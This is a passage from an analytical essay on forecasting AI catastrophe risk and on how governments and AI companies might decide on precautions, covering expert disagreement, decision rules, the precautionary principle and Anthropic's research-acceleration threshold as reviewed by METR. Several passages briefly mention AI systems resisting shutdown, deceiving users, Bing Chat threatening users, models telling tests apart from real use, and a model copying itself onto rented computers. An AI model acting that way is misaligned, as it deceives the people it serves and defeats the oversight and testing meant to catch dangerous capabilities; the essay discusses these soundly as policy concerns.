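| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least. One might have expected the reverse, because domain experts had done better on AI benchmarks in the XPT. The virologists' main mistake was about beginners rather than AI. They were closer than the superforecasters on AI's relative effect, expecting AI to raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double. Both rankings are uncertain because the groups were small.

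Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of opinion narrowed notably, though they had also seen one another's forecasts. They still considered such trials relevant. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

### Estimates of extinction

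Experts disagree much more about the risk of human extinction. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online with others of their own type and could revise their answers. Months of debate barely moved either group. The paper treats the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe as the gold standard, because the participants had a forecasting record or relevant expertise, and an incentive to do well. These may be the best forecasts available, but participants' accuracy on resolved questions barely correlated with how worried they were.

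The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a closer form of debate, summarised in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk worked with 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts. The organisers had found the concerned participants through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, so the gap between the groups' views isn't a measure of disagreement among experts generally.

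At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited an outside development, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

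Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own and resist attempts to shut them down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

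A crux narrows the gap on average only if the two sides also disagree about how likely each outcome is. Each side expects its own forecast to stay the same on average, since otherwise it should change the forecast now. Suppose a concerned expert whose forecast is 25% gives some warning sign a 50% chance, and would move to 35% if it appeared and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic whose forecast is 1% gives the sign a 10% chance, and would move to 5% if it appeared and about 0.6% if it didn't. The gap would grow from 24 points to 30 if the sign appeared, and shrink to about 14 if it didn't. Using the average of their two probabilities for the sign, 30%, the expected gap is about 19 points. That would close a fifth of the disagreement, about four times as much as the METR question did.

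### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The groups differed on how long AI would take to far surpass people in all relevant areas, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Capability trends help forecast the timing, but are little help with the other three questions.

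The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or in people's well-being. The median estimate was then 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, so the sceptics did not think that advanced AI was safe. But because the question changed both the period and the outcomes, it is impossible to tell how much each change narrowed the gap.

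Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that had little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make humanity's rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans came. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting, so strengthening a single step would probably not change their minds.

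For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. The researchers think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, although deference to friends and colleagues could produce the same pattern. If deference is the cause, a panel of friends and colleagues contains fewer independent opinions than it has members.

Disagreement is also only part of the uncertainty. In the LEAP panel's forecasts, about half of the variation lies between experts, and the rest is uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. The two parts add up as

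total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts

Suppose each expert's forecast of a date has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of 10 years. The total standard deviation is then about 14 years. A government that consulted a single expert would see only that expert's own uncertainty of 10 years. But even if the panel settled all its disagreements, the total would fall only to 10 years.

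### Whether these probabilities can guide policy

In a July 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters have neither similar past cases nor an accepted theory for extinction from AI, so they have to rely on subjective judgement. Putting a number on that judgement makes it look more exact than it is.

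A good forecasting record doesn't solve this, because scoring barely penalises people for exaggerating the chance of rare events. If the true chance is 0.1% and someone says 1%, the tenfold error adds only 0.00008 to their expected squared error. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Forecasters could therefore score well enough to be called superforecasters and still be wrong by a factor of ten about unlikely disasters.

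Defenders of these estimates can reply that leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement. A government that ignores a risk is acting as if the risk were small, and stating a number at least lets critics challenge that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also gives no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, since it applies equally to both figures. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this point, because they object to basing policy on any such figure.

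Their criticism is convincing for a single probability of extinction. Changing the format of a question can move the public's answers by almost six orders of magnitude, and two groups of capable people remained more than a hundredfold apart after eight weeks of discussion, so an average of their answers deserves little trust. The criticism is weaker for estimates of individual steps, because researchers can sometimes check them. The virologists expected 30% of beginners without AI to succeed, and within months a trial showed that the true figure was about 7%.

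### Locating a disagreement

If one adviser tells the government that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is 10% and another says 0.2%, the government should first check that they mean the same event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. That result can be consistent with a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, because the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The 24 risks also overlap, so one disaster could count under several of them. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

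If the second adviser had extinction in mind, and gives 2% for an event that kills more than a million people, the definition explains much of the difference. The advisers were 50-fold apart and are now only fivefold apart. The government can then ask both of them to split the forecast into steps, each on the assumption that the previous one has happened:

| Step | First adviser | Second adviser |
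|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people by 2040 | 80% | 50% |
| It pursues harmful goals, or people misuse it on a large scale | 50% | 20% |
| Safeguards fail and more than a million people die | 25% | 20% |
| All three | 10% | 2% |

The remaining factor of five is the product of ratios of 1.6, 2.5 and 1.25. Because the steps multiply, it is fairest to divide the gap using logarithms, as Murray and colleagues do when they calculate how much each factor contributes to an increase in cyber risk. Harmful goals and misuse account for 57% of the gap, the timing of AI progress for 29% and safeguards for 14%. Another year of capability measurements would mainly help resolve the disagreement about timing.

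The government still needs to know whether the advisers disagree about facts or about how the world works. It can ask them to predict the result of a specific experiment and to say how each possible result would change their forecasts. If they predict different results but agree on what each would imply, their disagreement is factual and the experiment is worth paying for. The dispute over whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory was largely factual in this sense.

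If two advisers predict the same result but would draw different conclusions from it, they have different models of the world. Both might expect tests to show that today's AI systems sometimes deceive their users. One might take this as a warning about far more capable systems, and the other as a fault that engineers will fix. More tests of the same type won't settle their disagreement. It would be more useful to ask each adviser what their model rules out, then look for a result that would surprise only one of them.

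People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about values. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone else could accept the 1% and still oppose slowing AI down, because they put more weight on the diseases it might cure in the meantime. Better forecasts wouldn't settle that argument, because it is about how much people should give up to reduce a risk.

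## From disputed forecasts to precautionary decisions

A government has to decide what to do about AI even while its advisers disagree, because doing nothing is also a decision. People who want it to act now usually argue along these lines:

1. Capability trends show that AI is improving fast.
2. A substantial share of experts expect serious harm.
3. Neither the trends nor the experts are reliable enough to settle the question alone.
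4. Doing too little would cost more than doing too much.
5. Governments should therefore act before the experts agree.

The claim about trends has the best support. METR's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and most forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks. But this is evidence about capability, and more capable AI systems aren't necessarily more harmful.

The claim that experts expect a catastrophe is too strong, since few think it more likely than not. The median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median domain expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. It is more accurate to say that many experts think the probability is too high to ignore. That is enough for the argument, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

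Neither expert judgement nor capability trends are reliable alone. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. But unreliable forecasts can be wrong in either direction, so a government that distrusts a forecast of 3% has no more reason to replace it with 10% than with 0.3%. Its distrust is only a reason not to treat a low forecast as proof of safety.

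### Whether two weak sources support each other

Two weak sources of evidence can make a strong case together if they are independent. Suppose the government starts with a 1% probability of serious harm, and the trend and the experts' warnings are each three times as likely if the harm is coming as if it isn't. If the two are independent, they multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability to 8.3%. If the experts are worried only because they have seen the trend, the odds should only triple, which raises the probability to 2.9%.

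The truth probably lies between what experts predict and what capability trends suggest. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. It is therefore safer to use trends to estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive, and experts to judge what would follow, than to treat agreement between the two as independent evidence for the same conclusion.

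### What each mistake would cost

Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against the claim that inaction does more harm than early action. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could put dangerous systems into use without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared early will still have useful staff and testing facilities. But badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Pointing only to the worst case can also justify almost any amount of spending.

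So the claim is true of only some precautions. Training a few dozen inspectors costs little even if they turn out to have little to do, while a worldwide ban on advanced AI would mean giving up a great deal if the danger was imaginary. The advice to act before the experts agree is therefore incomplete unless it names the action.

### The expected-loss rule

The government can compare the costs for one measure at a time. Let C be the cost of the measure, L the loss if the harm occurs, and e the share of the risk that the measure removes. If the probability of harm is p, the measure saves p × e × L on average, so it is worth its cost if

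p > C/(e × L)

Suppose the government could spend $1 billion on an agency that contains AI-driven cyberattacks. A major attack would do $50 billion of damage, and the agency would cut that by 40%, or $20 billion. The expected savings therefore exceed the agency's cost if the probability of an attack is above 1/20, or 5%. If the experts all put the probability above 5%, the government can justify the spending even if they disagree about how likely an attack is.

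The government's two experts put the probability at 0.5% and 12%, and whether it should set up the agency depends on how it combines these estimates. Their average is 6.25%, which is high enough to justify the agency, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 2.6%, which is too low. Both calculations give the experts equal weight and assume the same costs.

Averaging suits a case where one expert has the right picture of the world and nobody knows which. That seems closer to the dispute over AI risk, because months of debate have barely changed either side's views. The government should choose the rule for combining forecasts before it sees them, so that it can't pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

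With a weighted average, the government should act if it gives the worried expert more than 39% of the weight. With the geometric mean, the threshold is 71%. If the government trusts the two experts about equally, whether it should act still depends on which rule it uses.

The other numbers matter just as much, and people argue about them less. If the agency would cut the damage by only 20%, the threshold is 10% and neither pooling rule supports creating the agency. If an attack would cost $100 billion, the threshold is 2.5% and both rules support it. A government could easily spend a year refining its estimate of p without anyone checking whether the agency would work.

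### Deciding without an agreed probability

Some people would say 0.5% and 12% are too far apart to combine. There are decision rules for this situation, and they work quite differently.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of $50 billion without the agency and $31 billion with it, counting the agency's $1 billion cost and $30 billion of remaining damage. The government should therefore set up the agency, however unlikely the attack is.

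This answer depends on how the agency reduces the damage. Suppose that, instead of cutting the damage by 40%, it stops four attacks in ten completely and has no effect on the other six. The expected saving is the same, but the worst outcome with the agency is now a loss of $51 billion, because the government might pay for it and still suffer the full attack. Maximin then favours doing nothing, because the worst loss without the agency is $1 billion smaller. Few people would accept that as a reason to go without protection.

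In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin, but only under strict conditions. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, and they must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options they reject must have outcomes they can't accept. They must consider only realistic outcomes, since otherwise they could always imagine something worse.

AI catastrophe arguably meets the condition about probabilities. Whether it meets the condition about gains depends on the policy. A monitoring agency wouldn't stop anyone from using AI to develop medicines, but a long ban on advanced AI might, and many people care a great deal about those medicines. Gardiner's conditions therefore fit a ban much less well than policies that guard against extreme disasters without sacrificing major benefits.

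A less extreme rule, maximin expected utility, uses a range of probabilities instead of ignoring them. The government works out each option's expected loss at every probability in the range and chooses the option with the lowest maximum. Here both options have their maximum at 12%, where the expected loss is $6 billion without the agency and $4.6 billion with it, so the government chooses the agency. The drawback is that the most worried expert effectively decides, which gives experts who know this a reason to exaggerate. If the government dropped the expert who forecast 12% and the next highest forecast was 4%, it would do nothing.

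Minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have been best. If the true probability is 0.5%, the government loses $0.9 billion on average by having the agency. If it is 12%, the government loses $1.4 billion on average by not having it. The rule therefore favours setting up the agency, which limits the largest possible regret to $0.9 billion. With only two options, as here, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the average of the lowest and highest probabilities, so it gives those two forecasts equal weight and the ones in between no weight.

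| Rule | Without the agency ($ billion) | With the agency ($ billion) | Set it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, average of the experts | 3.13 | 2.88 | Yes |
| Expected loss, geometric mean of odds | 1.28 | 1.77 | No |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | 50 | 31 | Yes |
| Maximin expected utility | 6 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1.4 | 0.9 | Yes |

The agency is the better choice in four of the five calculations, but these results are not independent support for it, because all five calculations use the same guesses. If the agency cost $3 billion instead of $1 billion, it would be the better choice only under maximin.

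### Versions of the precautionary principle

Environmental law has applied the precautionary principle to similar disputes for decades. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) distinguishes a weak version of the principle from a strong one. In the weak version, uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to take precautions. In the strong version, uncertainty is itself a reason to take them, so anyone who can't rule out a serious harm must take serious measures against it.

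The weak version is hard to reject, but it doesn't tell the government whether to set up its agency. The strong version does, but it has attracted more criticism. Buchak lists three complaints: it lacks a good justification, it is vague, and it considers only the worst case even though every policy carries some risk of harm. *The Precautionary Principle: A New Approach to Public Decision-Making?* avoids some of these problems by treating the principle as guidance on how to set up a decision. *The precautionary principle* would require the government to compare realistic alternatives, include the uncertain outcomes, and then apply an ordinary decision rule.

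Buchak herself proposes giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. In one of her examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome. A 97.5% chance of avoiding an attack then counts as about 95%, and the attack gets a weight of about 5% instead of 2.5%. This halves the agency's threshold for acting to about 2.5%, so even the geometric mean of 2.6% just exceeds it.

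She thinks people can reasonably differ in how cautious they are. But when a policy affects people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, she thinks the government should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. She is writing about climate change, but an AI catastrophe would also affect many people who are not yet born. Caution also matters more when people take a gamble only once, because good and bad luck cannot even out.

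*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this kind of caution from a dislike of unknown probabilities. Someone who supports the agency only because the experts disagree should become less keen on it if the experts agree on 2.6%, whereas someone with Buchak's attitude to bad outcomes would still want it.

### Waiting for better information

The government could also wait a year to see whether it becomes clearer which expert is right. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely to be right and expects to know which one is by next year. If it sets up the agency now, its expected loss is $2.88 billion. If it could wait at no risk, it would set up the agency only if the worried expert was right, and its expected loss would be $2.43 billion. Knowing which expert was right would therefore be worth $450 million, almost half the cost of the agency.

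Waiting usually has drawbacks, though, because staff take time to train and an agency that starts late may be less effective. In this example, waiting is better only if the late agency would still remove more than 25% of the risk, compared with 40% if it started now. If AI capabilities are doubling every few months, a year's delay could easily push the reduction below 25%. The estimate also assumes that the dispute will be over in a year, which seems optimistic given how little the experts have changed their views so far.

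The case for acting early is stronger when a government can cancel the measure later. If it could close the agency after a year and recover half the money, the expected loss from acting now would fall to $2.68 billion, and waiting would be worthwhile only if an agency set up late removed at least 32% of the risk.

The same reasoning applies to companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can't recall an AI model after publishing its weights. If they wait, they can still publish it later, so a delay keeps more options open. But a pause in development may be harder to reverse than it looks, because a temporary rule can become permanent if nobody wants to take responsibility for lifting it.

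### Precautions that cause harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing. Regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids every option. People miss this because they notice some risks and overlook others. A strict law on AI might prevent an accident in one country but push the same research into another with fewer safeguards.

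This is a serious problem for anyone who considers only the worst case, since both options may end in disaster. The expected-loss rule can handle it by adding the expected loss from the new risk to the cost. If the agency had a 0.5% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster of its own, perhaps because somebody stole its hacking tools, its effective cost would be $1.25 billion and the threshold would be 6.25%, exactly the average of the two experts' forecasts. Any greater chance of backfiring would reverse the decision, so the government needs to estimate the risks of its precautions as carefully as the risks of AI.

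### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

The expected-loss rule also has a problem when the loss is enormous. If L were a million times larger in the example, the rule would require the government to pay for the agency even if the chance of disaster were one in 20 million. Someone who values the lives of all future generations could make L larger still, and the rule would then justify almost any sacrifice to prevent extinction, even if the scenario had little support.

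One reply is that the forecasts for AI aren't this small. Even the XPT superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and governments already spend money on less likely risks. But this reply works only if such figures are meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

A government could refuse to act on any probability below a fixed floor. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks judged less likely than one in 100,000 years. Any such floor is arbitrary, and a risk just below it doesn't deserve to be ignored completely. It may be better to consider e as well. A person who invents a one-in-a-billion disaster usually has no idea whether the proposed measure would prevent it or make it worse, and in that case the expected benefit is about zero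 however large L is.

### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to extinction risks, has recently made the case against long delays. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk x of killing everybody would therefore raise average life expectancy if

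(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would be 33%, though that is still far above what most experts expect.

Developers can delay a launch instead of launching immediately or never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, a delay is often worthwhile. In most of his scenarios it lasts months or a few years, and it is longer for people who are averse to risk or discount the distant future. He generally favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full use, because researchers could learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors.

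His model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 more years on average. But the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. By his own reasoning, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of killing everybody by roughly 0.75 percentage points, rather than 2.5.

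In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation counts only people who are already alive, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. It also assumes that people want to maximise the length and quality of their lives. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

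Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and that his results aren't a policy recommendation. Including those generations could reverse his conclusion, since even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might then justify a long wait. Still, he is right that delay causes losses, and supporters of a pause should include them in C. This is only a weak objection to measures that delay nothing, such as the cybersecurity agency.

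He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Research could move into secret or military projects. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making later progress more sudden and more dangerous. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, but each is a reason to prefer a precaution that is easy to adjust.

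### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Politicians argue about how much evidence a government needs before it may regulate, and seldom write down C, L and e. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, and 16 co-authors wrote that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill intended to prevent AI catastrophes.

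Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster produces no evidence beforehand. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine safely about 39% of the time, so those nine flights were weak evidence that *Challenger* was safe.

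Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They add that Bommasani and colleagues' article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong, and people with no financial interest have made it too.

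The more useful part of their reply distinguishes two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by banning some uses. Process regulation governs the procedures they follow, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess the risks and report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because governments would get the missing knowledge that way. They propose 15 such measures, including protection for whistleblowers and risk assessments by independent outsiders.

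The expected-loss rule explains why this is attractive. An accident-reporting law may not prevent any accidents directly, so its e could be close to zero. Its benefit is better information for later decisions. In the example, learning which expert was right would be worth $450 million to the government. Even for someone who thinks the danger is probably small, the law is worthwhile if it costs less than the information it provides is worth.

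Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden on developers. They describe the burden of registering a few extra systems as practically negligible, which is probably true for large companies. But 15 requirements together could be hard on small developers, and Bostrom warns that filling in forms can crowd out real safety work. These are reasons to limit the rules to the largest developers and drop reports that nobody reads, rather than to do without the information.

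Since then, the two sides have moved closer. In 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued in *Science* that policy should also help produce evidence faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends several forms of "evidence-generating policy". Because the science of testing AI is immature, it accepts a broader range of evidence than medicine often does, including careful analysis of a technology's context and history.

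The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act too early, or may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report doesn't recommend any particular policy, but it notes that the evidence is much stronger for some risks, such as AI-generated media and cyberattacks, than for those that depend on future capabilities. A single standard of evidence for all of AI policy would therefore make little sense.

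### Commitments that wait for evidence

If-then commitments are a compromise between acting now and waiting. A government or company agrees in advance to take a certain measure if tests show a certain capability. Nobody has to agree on when or whether the capability will arrive.

Suppose the government asks its two experts how their forecasts would change if an AI system broke into a well-defended network without help. The sceptic gives this a 5% chance of happening in the next few years and, if it did, would raise the forecast of a major attack from 0.5% to 8%. The worried expert gives it a 35% chance and would go from 12% to 30%. Both forecasts would then be above the 5% threshold, so both experts would support the agency. If the break-in didn't happen, the worried expert would drop to about 2.3% and the sceptic to 0.1%, and neither would support it. So although they disagree about what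 the government should do today, they can both agree to a commitment to set up the agency if such a break-in happens. The sceptic expects this commitment to cost very little, because the sceptic thinks the condition will probably never be met.

Even Bostrom's analysis supports basing the launch decision on safety tests rather than a fixed date. When he adds such tests to his model, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. His hypothetical tests are crude, and a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass any one of them 80% of the time. They still improve the outcome, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

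The main difficulty is choosing a trigger that comes early enough. If a law takes two years to prepare and the time horizon of AI systems doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon will grow about 100-fold in the meantime. A government that fears systems capable of 1,000-hour projects would therefore have to start work on the law when systems can do 10-hour projects. Public models have already passed that point. For measures this slow, the trigger may already have passed, in which case a commitment to act at the trigger means acting now.

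Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers will work. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically in response. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once a system reaches them. Sarma and colleagues would rather use triggers to force a reassessment, for example when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. By August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad supervision, so this reassessment may not be far off.

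A compulsory review is easier to agree on than a compulsory response, but also easier to ignore. A government could combine the two by making cheap, reversible measures automatic and leaving expensive ones to a review with a deadline.

Triggers also need reliable tests. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might not show a dangerous capability during testing. The commitment should therefore say what happens when the results are unclear. If the measure applies only after a test has proved the danger, a poor test will make dangerous models look safe. Applying the measure unless tests can rule the danger out gives developers a reason to pay for better tests.

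Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. They want governments to be able to check and enforce companies' commitments, and to prepare their own responses. If a model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, officials would need to know which agency was in charge and whether that agency could legally shut the computers down.

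Governments can prepare for AI crises without a forecast. Mengesha and colleagues sorted possible crises into four classes and looked for responses that would help in many of them. In a small pilot, they rated 13 of 65 possible government powers under five decision rules, including one that counted only the worst cases. The powers to speed up institutions' responses and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured the power to restrict AI systems already in use. The researchers did the ratings themselves and don't put much weight on the exact order. But if larger studies find the same pattern, a government could begin by preparing for faster responses and joint action before deciding between one expert's estimate of 0.5% and another's of 12%.

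## How AI companies decide that a danger threshold is met

Several AI companies have made if-then commitments by publishing danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Each company decides for itself whether its models have reached them. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best-documented case, because the company changed both the threshold and the evidence it used during 2026 while METR reviewed its reasoning.

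### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so its case depended on showing that the model couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

Automated tests could no longer show whether Opus 4.6 had met the danger threshold, because the model was close to the maximum score on most of them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

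Five of the 16 participants first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

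Even 16 clear answers of "under 50%" would have been weak evidence, because the result would have looked the same whether every employee privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also thought the wording could have encouraged low answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers could only make the result less worrying, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. After its trial with software developers, METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

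METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided whether to release the model.

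METR also objected that the danger could remain even if full automation was ruled out. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously. A threshold based on replacing a researcher might then be reached too late.

### A threshold based on speed

Anthropic's later threshold addresses this objection because it is based on how fast AI is improving. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

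This threshold is closer to what people worry about, and it doesn't require AI to replace anyone completely. But it is harder to apply, because someone has to choose an earlier period to compare against, measure progress in both periods and work out what caused any change. Counting expected changes gives the company time to prepare, but it also makes the decision depend partly on a forecast.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) kept the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because models had reached the limits of its best task-based tests. The public version of Anthropic's report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

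*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

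The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so Anthropic would have informed the public better by saying "roughly two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The word "expect" makes Anthropic's position harder to defend, because a company that estimates its acceleration at just below two and is about to train better models has good reason to expect more than two.

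### METR's estimate of the acceleration

For METR's November assessment, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to test the unreleased models themselves.

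Their main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

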